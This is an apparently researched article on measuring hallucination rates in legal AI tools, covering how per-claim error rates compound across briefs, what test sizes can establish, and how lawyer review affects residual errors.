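Whether or not errors are independent, the average number of errors per document is *n* × *p*, and the share of documents with at least one error cannot be higher than that. When errors cluster, the same number of errors falls in fewer documents.

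The formula is best known from a debate about whether language models can write long texts at all, in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied it to tokens in 2023. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token outputs will be entirely correct, and much longer ones almost never will be. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that tokens are not equally likely to be wrong and that errors are not independent. They argue that only about a tenth of tokens depend on distant context and carry a serious risk, and that errors tend to cluster. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also calls the independence assumption naive.

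These objections weaken the argument about tokens more than the one about citations. A reader can ignore a clumsy word, and a model can correct itself in a later sentence, but nothing later in a brief makes up for an invented case. Unequal risk within a single document also changes the overall chance of an error very little. If 16 citations in a brief each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong and four obscure ones each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one error is 19.8%. Applying the average rate to all 20 gives 19.5%.

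### Eight systems and 317 questions

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a study from the University of Luxembourg, measured both rates for eight RAG systems, so its figures can be used to test the formula on legal answers. It covered the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French.

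Each system combined one of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4 or GPT-5) with one of two search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5 ranks them by similarity of meaning. All four models are more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but the relationship between the two kinds of rate should become outdated more slowly.

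The questions came from ClaimRAG-LAW, a dataset the same team presented in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026). GPT-4 wrote 317 questions and reference answers based on the two laws, and one legal expert reviewed them all. GPT-4 may therefore have had an advantage in the test.

An automatic checker split each answer into claims. A claim counted as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor the passages the system had retrieved supported it. This definition misses some legal mistakes, such as a claim taken faithfully from the wrong article of a law. About half of the claims that BM25+GPT-5 made about the GDPR were not in the reference answers, but retrieved passages supported nearly all of those. Many were presumably correct extra detail, but the score does not measure how many.

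Das and colleagues also report a strict rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. The tables below give their results and the answer-level rate that the formula predicts from the first two columns.

Results on the GDPR (149 questions):

| System | Claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers hallucinated | Formula's prediction | Answers hallucinated (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
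| BM25+Llama | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 39% | 20.8% |
| BM25+Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 29% | 20.8% |
| BM25+GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 33% | 14.7% |
| BM25+GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% | 10.7% |
| E5+Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 60% | 24.1% |
| E5+Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 25% | 10.7% |
| E5+GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 19% | 11.4% |
| E5+GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 42% | 5.3% |

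Results on the civil code (168 questions):

| System | Claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers hallucinated | Formula's prediction | Answers hallucinated (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25+Llama | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% | 70% | 24.4% |
| BM25+Mixtral | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% | 68% | 27.9% |
| BM25+GPT-4 | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% | 25% | 20.8% |
| BM25+GPT-5 | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% | 9% | 16.6% |
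| E5+Llama | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% | 49% | 27.9% |
| E5+Mixtral | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% | 18% | 20.2% |
| E5+GPT-4 | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% | 13% | 14.8% |
| E5+GPT-5 | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% | 27% | 20.8% |

The strict rates are not reliable. A contradicted claim is also a hallucinated one, so the strict rate should never exceed the rate of hallucinated claims, but it does for four systems on the civil code and one on the GDPR. The checker is probably part of the problem. When Das and colleagues compared it with their expert's labels, it found only one of the seven contradicted claims about the GDPR and raised nearly 40 false alarms. On the civil code, it found eight of 24 and raised 25 false alarms.

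### Question types, users and a second set of questions

About 85% of the 317 questions involved general legal research. The share of hallucinated answers to these ranged from 21% to 47% for the GDPR and from 10% to 39% for the civil code. Another 33 questions asked for specific facts, and three depended on place or date, which was too few to analyse.

Only 13 questions had a false premise. One, for example, asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement. BM25+Mixtral hallucinated on all five false-premise questions about the civil code, while BM25+GPT-5 hallucinated on none of the 13.

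GPT-4 wrote the questions to suit three kinds of user: legal experts, civil officers and ordinary citizens. In 12 of the 16 pairings of a system with a law, the citizen questions produced a lower hallucination rate than the expert questions. The citizen questions were mostly requests for single facts, and shorter answers may account for some of the difference. Das and colleagues conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging, which is true of some systems. BM25+Llama, for example, hallucinated on 80% of the citizen questions about the civil code and 26% of the expert questions.

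To test whether the results would generalize, the team had an outside legal expert write 142 new questions, half on each law, and ran the six systems that did not use Mixtral on them. The Llama systems again did badly. Das and colleagues take this as evidence that their findings generalize, but the leading system changed. On the original civil code questions, BM25+GPT-5 hallucinated in 8.3% of its answers, the lowest rate of all. On the new ones, its rate was 33.8%, level with one of the Llama systems. E5+GPT-4 now had the lowest rates, 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code, although its strict rates were again higher, at 18.3% and 23.9%, which should be impossible.

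The new set had far more false-premise questions, 26 on the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 on the civil code. BM25+GPT-5 hallucinated on nearly a third of them, though it had not hallucinated on any of the original 13. All six systems did worse on false premises than on the other main question types for the GDPR, but only two did for the civil code.

### Testing the formula

The formula overestimates the share of hallucinated answers in 15 of the 16 cases. It predicts 24% for BM25+GPT-5 on the GDPR, where the observed rate was 20.1%, and 70% for BM25+Llama on the civil code, where the observed rate was 45.8%.

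Part of the mismatch arises because Das and colleagues average the share of hallucinated claims in each answer, so an answer with two claims counts as much as one with 30. Their counts of hallucinated claims per answer make it possible to pool all the claims instead. BM25+Llama made 154 hallucinated claims about the civil code, about 15% of its total. At that rate, the formula predicts 63%, so averaging by answer explains about 7 points of the 24-point gap.

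For BM25+GPT-5 on the GDPR, the formula is less accurate when claims are pooled across answers. The system made 51 hallucinated claims, or 1.9% of its total, so the formula predicts that 29% of answers contain at least one. The actual figure was 20.1%, and the earlier prediction of 24% was close partly by luck. If the 51 claims had fallen at random among 149 answers of equal length, they would have affected about 43 answers, but they affected only 30. Longer answers tend to contain more errors, but allowing for differences in length lowers the expected number only to about 40.

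The rest of the gap exists because hallucinated claims tend to cluster in the same answers, which leaves more answers with none. The clustering is usually mild. Across all the systems and both laws, about 61% of the answers with hallucinations contained just one hallucinated claim, but E5+GPT-5 gave one answer with eight and another with nine.

### Why errors cluster

Errors can cluster because one leads to another, or because something makes the whole answer unreliable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, looked for the first effect in biographies written by GPT-4o. A claim was slightly more likely to be false right after a false claim (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no clear effect on later claims. They also changed facts in the opening sentence, such as the subject's date of birth, and had the model continue. Accuracy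 fell by half a percentage point in the second sentence and did not fall over the rest of the biography.

GPT-4o wrote these biographies from memory, and errors may spread more easily in other tasks, particularly when an agent builds each step on the last. Still, the results suggest that most of the clustering in legal answers more likely comes from a shared cause than from errors spreading.

A hard question can cause several errors in the same answer. Suppose a tool makes ten claims per answer and gets none wrong on half of its questions, but gets 10% wrong on the other half. Its overall error rate per claim is 5%, and the formula gives errors in 40% of answers at that rate. But none of the easy answers and 65% of the hard ones will contain an error, which is 33% overall. Users who ask mostly hard questions are also much more exposed to errors than those who ask mostly easy ones, which the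 average doesn't show.

Bad retrieval is another, because if the search fetches the wrong articles, every claim in the answer is at risk. Das and colleagues report that on the civil code, BM25 found about 65% of the needed information in the runs with Llama and Mixtral, but about 90% in the runs with GPT-4 and GPT-5. The same search method should find the same passages whichever model is used, so something else in the set-up probably differed. Poorer retrieval may explain much of the hallucination in the two BM25 systems with the highest rates on the civil code, and it makes the comparison unfair to their models.

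*Mata v. Avianca* shows a third route, in which a request for authorities that do not exist produces several false citations at once.

### A brief with 20 citations

The table below shows the formula's results for a brief with 20 citations. The last column gives the possible range for a large set of such briefs, from the strongest possible clustering of errors to none.

| Error rate per citation | Average number of bad citations | Chance of at least one, if independent | Possible range |
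|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 2% | 0.1% to 2% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 1% to 20% |
| 5% | 1 | 64% | 5% to 100% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% of its tool's citations are correct, even if nearly one brief in five contained a bad one. To keep the chance of a bad citation in a brief below 5%, the tool would need an error rate of about 0.26% per citation, or one in 390.

Clustering would lower the 18%, but probably not by enough to change a firm's decision. In the most clustered of the Luxembourg results, the observed rate was 60% of the predicted one. A similar reduction would bring 18% down to about 11%. If nobody caught the bad citations, the firm would still file 20 in every 100 briefs, but they would be in fewer briefs. That may help a reviewer, because finding one bad citation is a good reason to check the rest of the brief.

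The formula gives a 22% chance of at least one fabricated citation among 20 for the best ChatGPT model that Liu and colleagues tested, which had a 1.23% fabrication rate, and a 74% chance for GPT-5.1, which had a 6.57% rate. Counting misgrounded citations as well would raise these chances, but ordinary drafting may be easier than the test prompts, which would lower them.

### Longer answers

A model can become more accurate per claim without producing more error-free answers if it also makes more claims per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on ChatGPT conversations users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. If "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer wrong claims, the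 formula implies that about a quarter more claims per answer would cancel most of the gain.

If answers become long enough, the share containing a hallucination can rise even as the error rate per claim falls. In the GDPR results, BM25+GPT-4 had a lower claim-level rate than E5+Mixtral (2.9% against 4.7%), but it made more than twice as many claims per answer, and 30.9% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 21.5%. A buyer would choose a different system depending on which rate the vendor reported. Both rates are valid, since the longer answers also contained more correct information.

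Legal drafting may be moving in the same direction. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document. If a model's error rate halved from 2% to 1% while its briefs grew from 10 citations to 20, the chance of at least one bad citation would stay at 18%.

Asking the same model for a longer answer can also raise the error rate per claim. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that 5.5% of claims were wrong at 100 words and 9.5% at 500. The model was more accurate when it split 400 words between two parts of a person's life than when it wrote all 400 about one. They conclude that it states the facts it recalls most reliably first, then less reliable ones. A lawyer's request for ten more supporting cases might have the same effect, although good search would reduce it.

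*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers tend to be longer than correct ones. Length is therefore a warning sign, but shortening an incorrect answer would not make it correct.

Comparing rates requires knowing the number of claims per answer, which vendors seldom publish. However, OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that GPT-5's reasoning version averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer. Since 4.5% of its claims were wrong, the formula implies that about 29% of its answers contained some error, or fewer if errors clustered in the same answers. By comparison, 4.8% contained a major error.

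OpenAI has since changed what it reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the August 2026 update to ChatGPT, measured errors per claim and per answer on three sets of difficult prompts, one of them made up of medical, legal and financial questions. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave only the rate per answer, along with how often the model repeated the specific error a user had flagged. Astra's rate per answer was substantially lower than Sol's, but without a rate per claim, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate claims and how much from any change in the number of claims.

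## How low an error rate can a test of a given size establish?

A legal research tool that makes no errors on 200 test questions could still have a true error rate of about 1.5%. To support a claim of under 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 questions without an error, and a claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000. These are best cases, because they assume that the questions are independent, that the grader catches every error, and that the system in use is the one that was tested.

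### Confidence intervals

In the Stanford test, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 34 of 202 questions, or 17%. Another 202 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different count, perhaps 29 or 40. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this variation, runs from about 12% to 23%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions.

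The usual textbook formula for an observed rate *p* in *n* items is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This formula works well for large tests but badly for small ones with few errors. If a system gets all 20 items on a test right, *p* is zero and the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the system never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true rates and found that, with 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval, used above for Lexis+ AI, or a simple Bayesian one. However, only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests at all.

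The width of an interval also depends on which kind of accuracy the tester wants to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval, because the score would have been different with a different selection of questions. A law firm nearly always wants the second, since its lawyers will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

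### When a test finds no errors

The formula for errors in a long document also applies to a test. If a system's true error rate is *p* and the items are independent, it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a 5% error rate has only a 0.6% chance of getting 100 items right, so a perfect score on 100 items is strong evidence against a rate that high. It is weak evidence against a 1% rate, because a system with that rate has a 37% chance of a perfect score.

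The upper limit is the error rate at which a clean run would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This 95% limit is one-sided because a test with no errors gives no reason to rule out very low error rates. Statisticians call the shortcut 3/*n* the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Items, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Rule of three |
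|---|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% | 13.6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

To support a claim that the error rate is under 1%, a tester needs 299 items if none has an error and 473 if one does. An imperfect grader also raises the upper limit on the true error rate. If the grader catches only 80% of hallucinations, a test of 200 answers with none flagged limits the true rate to about 1.9%.

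A test needs at least 2,995 items, all answered without error, to support a claim that the error rate is under 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives this figure for software that reads financial documents, as an illustration and not a standard sample size. The paper would allow automatic processing only if the upper limit on the error rate, not just the observed rate, is below the maximum chosen by the workflow's owner. Under that rule, a vendor with no errors on 50 questions would fail a 1% threshold because 50 questions are too few to establish a rate that low.

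### Subgroups and rare, severe errors

A large test may include only a few questions of a particular type. The Stanford test had only 22 false-premise questions, so a tool that handled all of them correctly could still have an error rate of nearly 13% on such questions. The best result was one error, by Ask Practical Law AI, which gives an upper limit of about 20% on its error rate.

An upper limit on a system's error rate applies only to questions like those in the test. In the Luxembourg study of legal RAG systems, BM25+GPT-5 did not hallucinate on any of the original 13 false-premise questions, which gives an upper limit of 21% on its hallucination rate, but it hallucinated on nearly a third of the new set. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a system with a true rate of one-third would have only about a 0.5% chance of answering all 13 questions without hallucinating. The new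 questions were probably harder for it.

Severe errors are the hardest to show to be rare enough, because people tolerate so few of them. Suppose a tool invents an authority in one answer out of 2,000. A test of 200 questions has a 90% chance of finding no invented authorities, yet a firm that asks the tool 10,000 questions a year should expect five answers with invented authorities.

Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal failures that a single attempt would miss. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave the same statistical programming task 20 times to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, which has since been superseded. Three of the scripts failed to run. Two others ran but gave estimates that were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations. Someone who had asked for only one script would have had a 90% chance of missing this second kind of failure.

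Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have a good average. They compare AI testing with aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft system met this target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error. Aviation and nuclear engineers therefore also study how a system can fail. A legal team could do something similar, for example by blocking any citation that a database lookup cannot find.

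### The two mistakes a gate can make

A deployment gate can admit a bad system or refuse a good one. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls the probabilities of these mistakes the false-accept rate and the false-reject rate, and argues that developers must report both. A gate that refuses every system has a false-accept rate of zero, but it is useless because it also refuses the good ones.

Suppose a firm will admit a tool if it makes at most 2 errors on 200 independent questions. A tool with a true error rate of 1% has a 13.4% chance of making no errors, a 27.1% chance of making one and a 27.2% chance of making two, so its chance of admission is about 68%.

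| True error rate | Chance that the gate admits the tool | Chance that the gate refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 68% | 32% |
| 2% | 24% | 76% |
| 4% | 1% | 99% |

If the firm considers a 1% error rate acceptable and a 2% rate unacceptable, this gate is poor at telling them apart. It rejects nearly a third of tools at 1% and admits nearly a quarter of those at 2%. Allowing no errors would cut the chance of admitting a tool at 2% to under 2%, but it would also reject 87% of tools at 1%. Only a bigger test makes both mistakes less likely. With 1,000 questions and a maximum of 14 errors, the gate would reject about 8% of tools at 1% and admit about 10% of those at 2%.

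Factories have the same problem when they inspect a sample from a batch of goods. STAT T&E COE's *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013), a guide for military testers, recommends plotting the chance of acceptance against the true defect rate. In its example, a batch passes if no more than 12 of 86 sampled items fail. A batch with 10% defects has about a 90% chance of passing, and one with 20% has about a 10% chance. The tester first chooses these two defect rates and the chance of passing at each, then works out the sample size. A law firm could do the same before it commissions a test.

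The share of passing tools that are good also depends on the share of submitted tools that are good. Suppose ten vendors each submit a tool to the firm's original gate, and two of the tools have true error rates of 0.5% while the other eight have rates of 2%. On average, 1.8 of the good tools and 1.9 of the bad ones will pass. About half of the tools that pass would be unacceptable, even though the gate rejects most of the bad tools.

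### Related items

The calculations so far assume that errors on different items are independent. But a model may answer ten questions about the same statute incorrectly for the same reason. Errors also cluster within documents, so a test of 3,000 citations from 150 briefs provides less information than a test of 3,000 independent citations.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a score varies when several problems come from the same template. It used grade-school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. A small model's score on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of problems. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as before and contained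 the true score only 51% of the time.

A standard correction divides the number of items by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items from each source, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same source, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always matching). Suppose a legal test has ten questions on each of 20 statutes, and *ρ* is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 200 questions provide as much information as about 105 independent ones. If the system made no errors, the upper limit on its error rate would then be roughly 2.8%, not 1.5%. If *ρ* were 0.74, as it was for the mathematics templates, the test would be equivalent to only 26 independent questions, and the upper limit would be about 11%.

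Legal questions are probably less alike than problems from one template. In Qiu's other main example, software tasks from the same code repository had a typical *ρ* of only about 0.03. A test with few sources gives a poor estimate of its own *ρ*, but using a value from earlier results on other questions brought the coverage of the intervals on the concentrated mathematics tests back to between 93% and 98%.

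Separate benchmarks can be related too. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how many tests a gate needs to admit mostly good candidates if each candidate must pass every test. In its example, bad candidates outnumber good ones by 100 to 1, and each test wrongly passes 30% of the bad candidates and fails 5% of the good ones. With eight independent tests, 99% of the admitted candidates are good. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.5 in the model, reaching 99% takes 5,182 tests, and the gate rejects more than 90% of the good candidates. These results are calculated rather than measured on real gates, but they are a reason not to count three similar citation benchmarks as three independent checks.

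### Outputs that vary between runs

Language models often give different answers to the same question. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero reduces this randomness but does not remove it, partly because of small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 deliberately hard legal questions, asking each question 20 times at temperature zero. The questions were based on federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. Claude 3.5 changed its answer about which side should win at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound legal analysis, so a changed answer is not necessarily a hallucination.

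Newer models gave more consistent answers on an easier task. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement. They sent each request twelve times. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same answer every time on 24 of 30 statements, Claude Sonnet 5 on 29 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on all 30. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as Gemini's were on five statements.

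Agents have more opportunities to vary because each step depends on the last. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The share of tasks each agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average attempt, but only 15.5% in every one of five attempts.

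Average scores varied much less in other measurements. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic language models, reports that almost 90% of its benchmark results varied by less than one point over three runs, although the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on one 100-question test. An average can stay steady while individual results change. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), ten models each attempted 28 physics software tasks five times. The standard deviation of their average scores was only about 1.3 points, but 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task passed in some runs and failed in others.

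A grader can also give different results on the same answers. When Masimov and colleagues ran their hallucination checker three times on the same cardiology answers, a single run found at most 41% of the errors that their audit later confirmed. Three runs together found between 71% and 80%, and only about 12% of the errors found were flagged in all three runs.

If a tester draws questions at random and asks each one once, the upper limit already allows for random variation in the answers. The limit is not valid if the tester counts repeated answers to the same question as separate questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou and Wen, 2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Pooling all the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. When the intervals were calculated correctly, extra runs could narrow them by at most 23%. A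 firm that wants a better estimate of its error rate should usually pay for more questions before more runs.

Rerunning a failed test until the tool passes makes the result weaker evidence of a low error rate. A tool with a true error rate of 2% has a 24% chance of passing the firm's test once, but a 55% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. The increase would be smaller if every attempt used the same questions, because the tool would tend to get the same ones wrong again.

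### Choosing the best of many systems

Testing many tools and picking the winner has a similar effect. Suppose ten tools all have a true error rate of 2%, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one makes two or fewer errors on 200 questions is 93%. The best of the ten will make 1.3 errors on average, an apparent error rate of 0.65%, which is about a third of the true rate. Tools tested on the same questions would tend to fail on the same ones, so the distortion would be smaller. Pollanen warns that the reliability calculated for a gate applies to a candidate chosen before the test, not to a winner picked afterwards.

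The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new questions. Another is to require stronger evidence for every tool by dividing the 5% chance of a mistake among them. With ten tools, each limit must then hold with 99.5% confidence, and claiming an error rate under 1% takes 528 items without an error instead of 299. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) notes that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so comparing a hundred tools takes less than ten times as many questions as comparing ten. A firm that wants limits for several practice areas to hold at once can use the same correction.

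Testers can also mislead themselves by stopping a test when the results so far look good. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that the ordinary limit no longer holds if the results decide when the test ends. Early stopping is legitimate if the tester sets suitable rules beforehand. In an example from *AgentAssay*, an agent should pass 90% of its trials and the tester wants to detect a drop to 80%. A fixed-size test needs about 109 trials. A sequential test, which decides after each trial whether to pass the agent, fail it or continue, needs about 52 on average if the agent has not got worse and 34 if it has.

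### Leaked questions and silent updates

A test item provides little evidence about the error rate if the model saw the answer in training. Suppose half of the 200 questions in a test have leaked and the tool answers those from memory. A run with no errors then contains only 100 real trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 3%, not 1.5%.

Leakage is a particular risk when benchmark builders reuse old material. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends keeping questions or answers private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers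 cannot see. The Stanford team published only half of its questions. If a new tool does much better on that half than on the private half, leakage is a likely reason.

Even an error-free run on private questions is evidence only about the version tested. Vendors can change the model behind a product without telling users, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme say that, for this reason, they cannot guarantee anyone can reproduce their results. The judge model may change too. *AGO AI Quality Gate* cancels a judge's validation whenever its model or version changes, but a firm can apply that rule only to changes it knows about.

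Regular retesting helps, but small retests often fail to detect that a system has got worse. In simulations for *AGO AI Quality Gate* with 20 to 200 test items, a simple gate approved 29% to 42% of the versions that had got worse. A more cautious gate, which calculated the probability of a meaningful decline, approved 22% to 35%.

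## What error rate is low enough once people check the output?

Suppose a law firm files 500 briefs a year with 20 citations each, and its AI tool gets 2% of the citations wrong. That makes 200 bad citations out of 10,000. If the firm's lawyers catch 90% of them before filing, 20 remain, in about 20 different briefs. Whether the firm should accept that depends on how much harm a bad citation does, how much time the tool saves, and how many mistakes the lawyers would have made without it.

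### The cost model

The expected harm in a year is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = volume × error rate × share missed in review × cost per error

A benchmark can estimate the error rate but not the share of errors that lawyers miss. Multiplying the two gives the residual error rate, the rate of errors that remain after review. If the error rate is 2% and lawyers miss 10% of errors, the residual error rate is 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. The table shows how much this rate depends on the share of errors lawyers catch.

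| Bad citations caught | Bad citations filed | Briefs with at least one | Tool error rate that would leave five bad citations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 166 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 100 | 91 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 40 | 39 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 20 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| 99% | 2 | 2 | 5% |

The third column assumes that errors are independent, and clustered errors would lower its figures. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% halves the number of bad citations filed, just as halving the tool's error rate would. A firm willing to file five bad citations a year could use a tool with a 5% error rate if its lawyers caught 99% of the errors. If they caught only half, the firm would need a tool with a 0.1% error rate. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take a test of about 3,000 citations with no errors.

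The cost per error is hard to estimate, but court fines give a rough idea of the direct cost. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief drafted with AI and for not being forthcoming about it. The Latin Times reported that two firms had to pay more than $30,000 in 2025. However, courts fine lawyers only for errors that somebody notices, and the fines don't account for harm to clients or to the firm's reputation.

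Suppose each bad citation the lawyers miss costs the firm $10,000 on average, and the tool saves two hours per brief after checking, at $300 an hour. The firm saves $300,000 a year. The expected harm is $200,000 a year if the lawyers catch 90% of the errors and $400,000 if they catch 80%, so the tool is worth using only if they catch more than 85%.

The firm should count only the harm that the tool adds. If its lawyers would have filed ten bad citations a year without AI, the break-even catch rate falls from 85% to 80%. Liu and colleagues found more than ten bad citations in excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed before 2022. Their dataset has 4,499 citations, so the human error rate was at least 0.2%, the same as the residual rate in the example. But these were mostly typos, which do far less harm than an invented case.

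### Why the catch rate changes with the tool

A reviewer who catches nearly every invented case may still miss many real cases that the tool has misdescribed. Suppose the firm's 200 bad citations break down as follows:

| Type of error | Number | Caught | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Real case misdescribed | 60 | 75% | 15 |
| Wrong page number | 40 | 90% | 4 |

The overall catch rate is 90%. If the vendor adds a database lookup that stops the tool from inventing cases, the error rate halves, from 2% to 1%. But the number of bad citations filed falls only from 20 to 19, because the lawyers were already catching almost all of the invented cases. Their catch rate drops to 81% even though they are checking just as carefully. A firm therefore can't assume that the catch rate it measured with one tool will hold for the next.

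These figures are made up, but some public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) did report that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One had asked the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis legal questions, such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. The answers sounded reasonable, but the cited cases often did not support them.

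Omissions are even harder to catch. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that nothing in a draft shows that it has left out a controlling case. A reviewer can find out only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do. The cost model covers only the errors a reader can see on the page, so it understates the harm from a tool that misses important authorities.

### How many errors do people catch?

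Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, writes that studies of legal AI have measured how often particular tools fail but not how likely people are to catch the failures. Researchers have measured how often people catch failures in cockpits, control rooms and clinics for decades. Those results suggest that people will miss some errors, but a law firm cannot learn from them whether its own reviewers catch 80% or 95% of errors.

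*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial, gives some indirect evidence. Law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal tool that uses retrieval), with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with Vincent AI had roughly the same hallucination rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new hallucinations. The students could have corrected these before handing in their work, so some errors evidently got past them. The result doesn't show what share of errors the students caught, because that would also require knowing how many they removed. Both tools are now well out of date.

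vLex, which makes Vincent AI, went further in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) and advertised that its tool hallucinated less than the students. Either way, the comparison with unaided students is useful because it measures the extra harm directly, without separate estimates of how often the tool errs and how often people catch the errors.

Surveys suggest that many people check only after something has gone wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. People without legal training may check even less. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyzed 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for legal advice, most of which did not mention checking. Some people may have checked without saying so, but the share of errors a firm catches is still a poor guide to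 the share tenants would catch when using a chatbot.

### The State Farm filings

Review can fail completely if lawyers think the software has already done it. In August 2026, lawyers defending the insurer State Farm admitted to filing AI-generated errors in a Los Angeles lawsuit over a fire-damaged house. Jacquelene Robinson, who had used the AI, confirmed that seven cases cited across eight filings did not exist, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*. Some case titles were also wrong, and some quotations did not appear in the cases cited.

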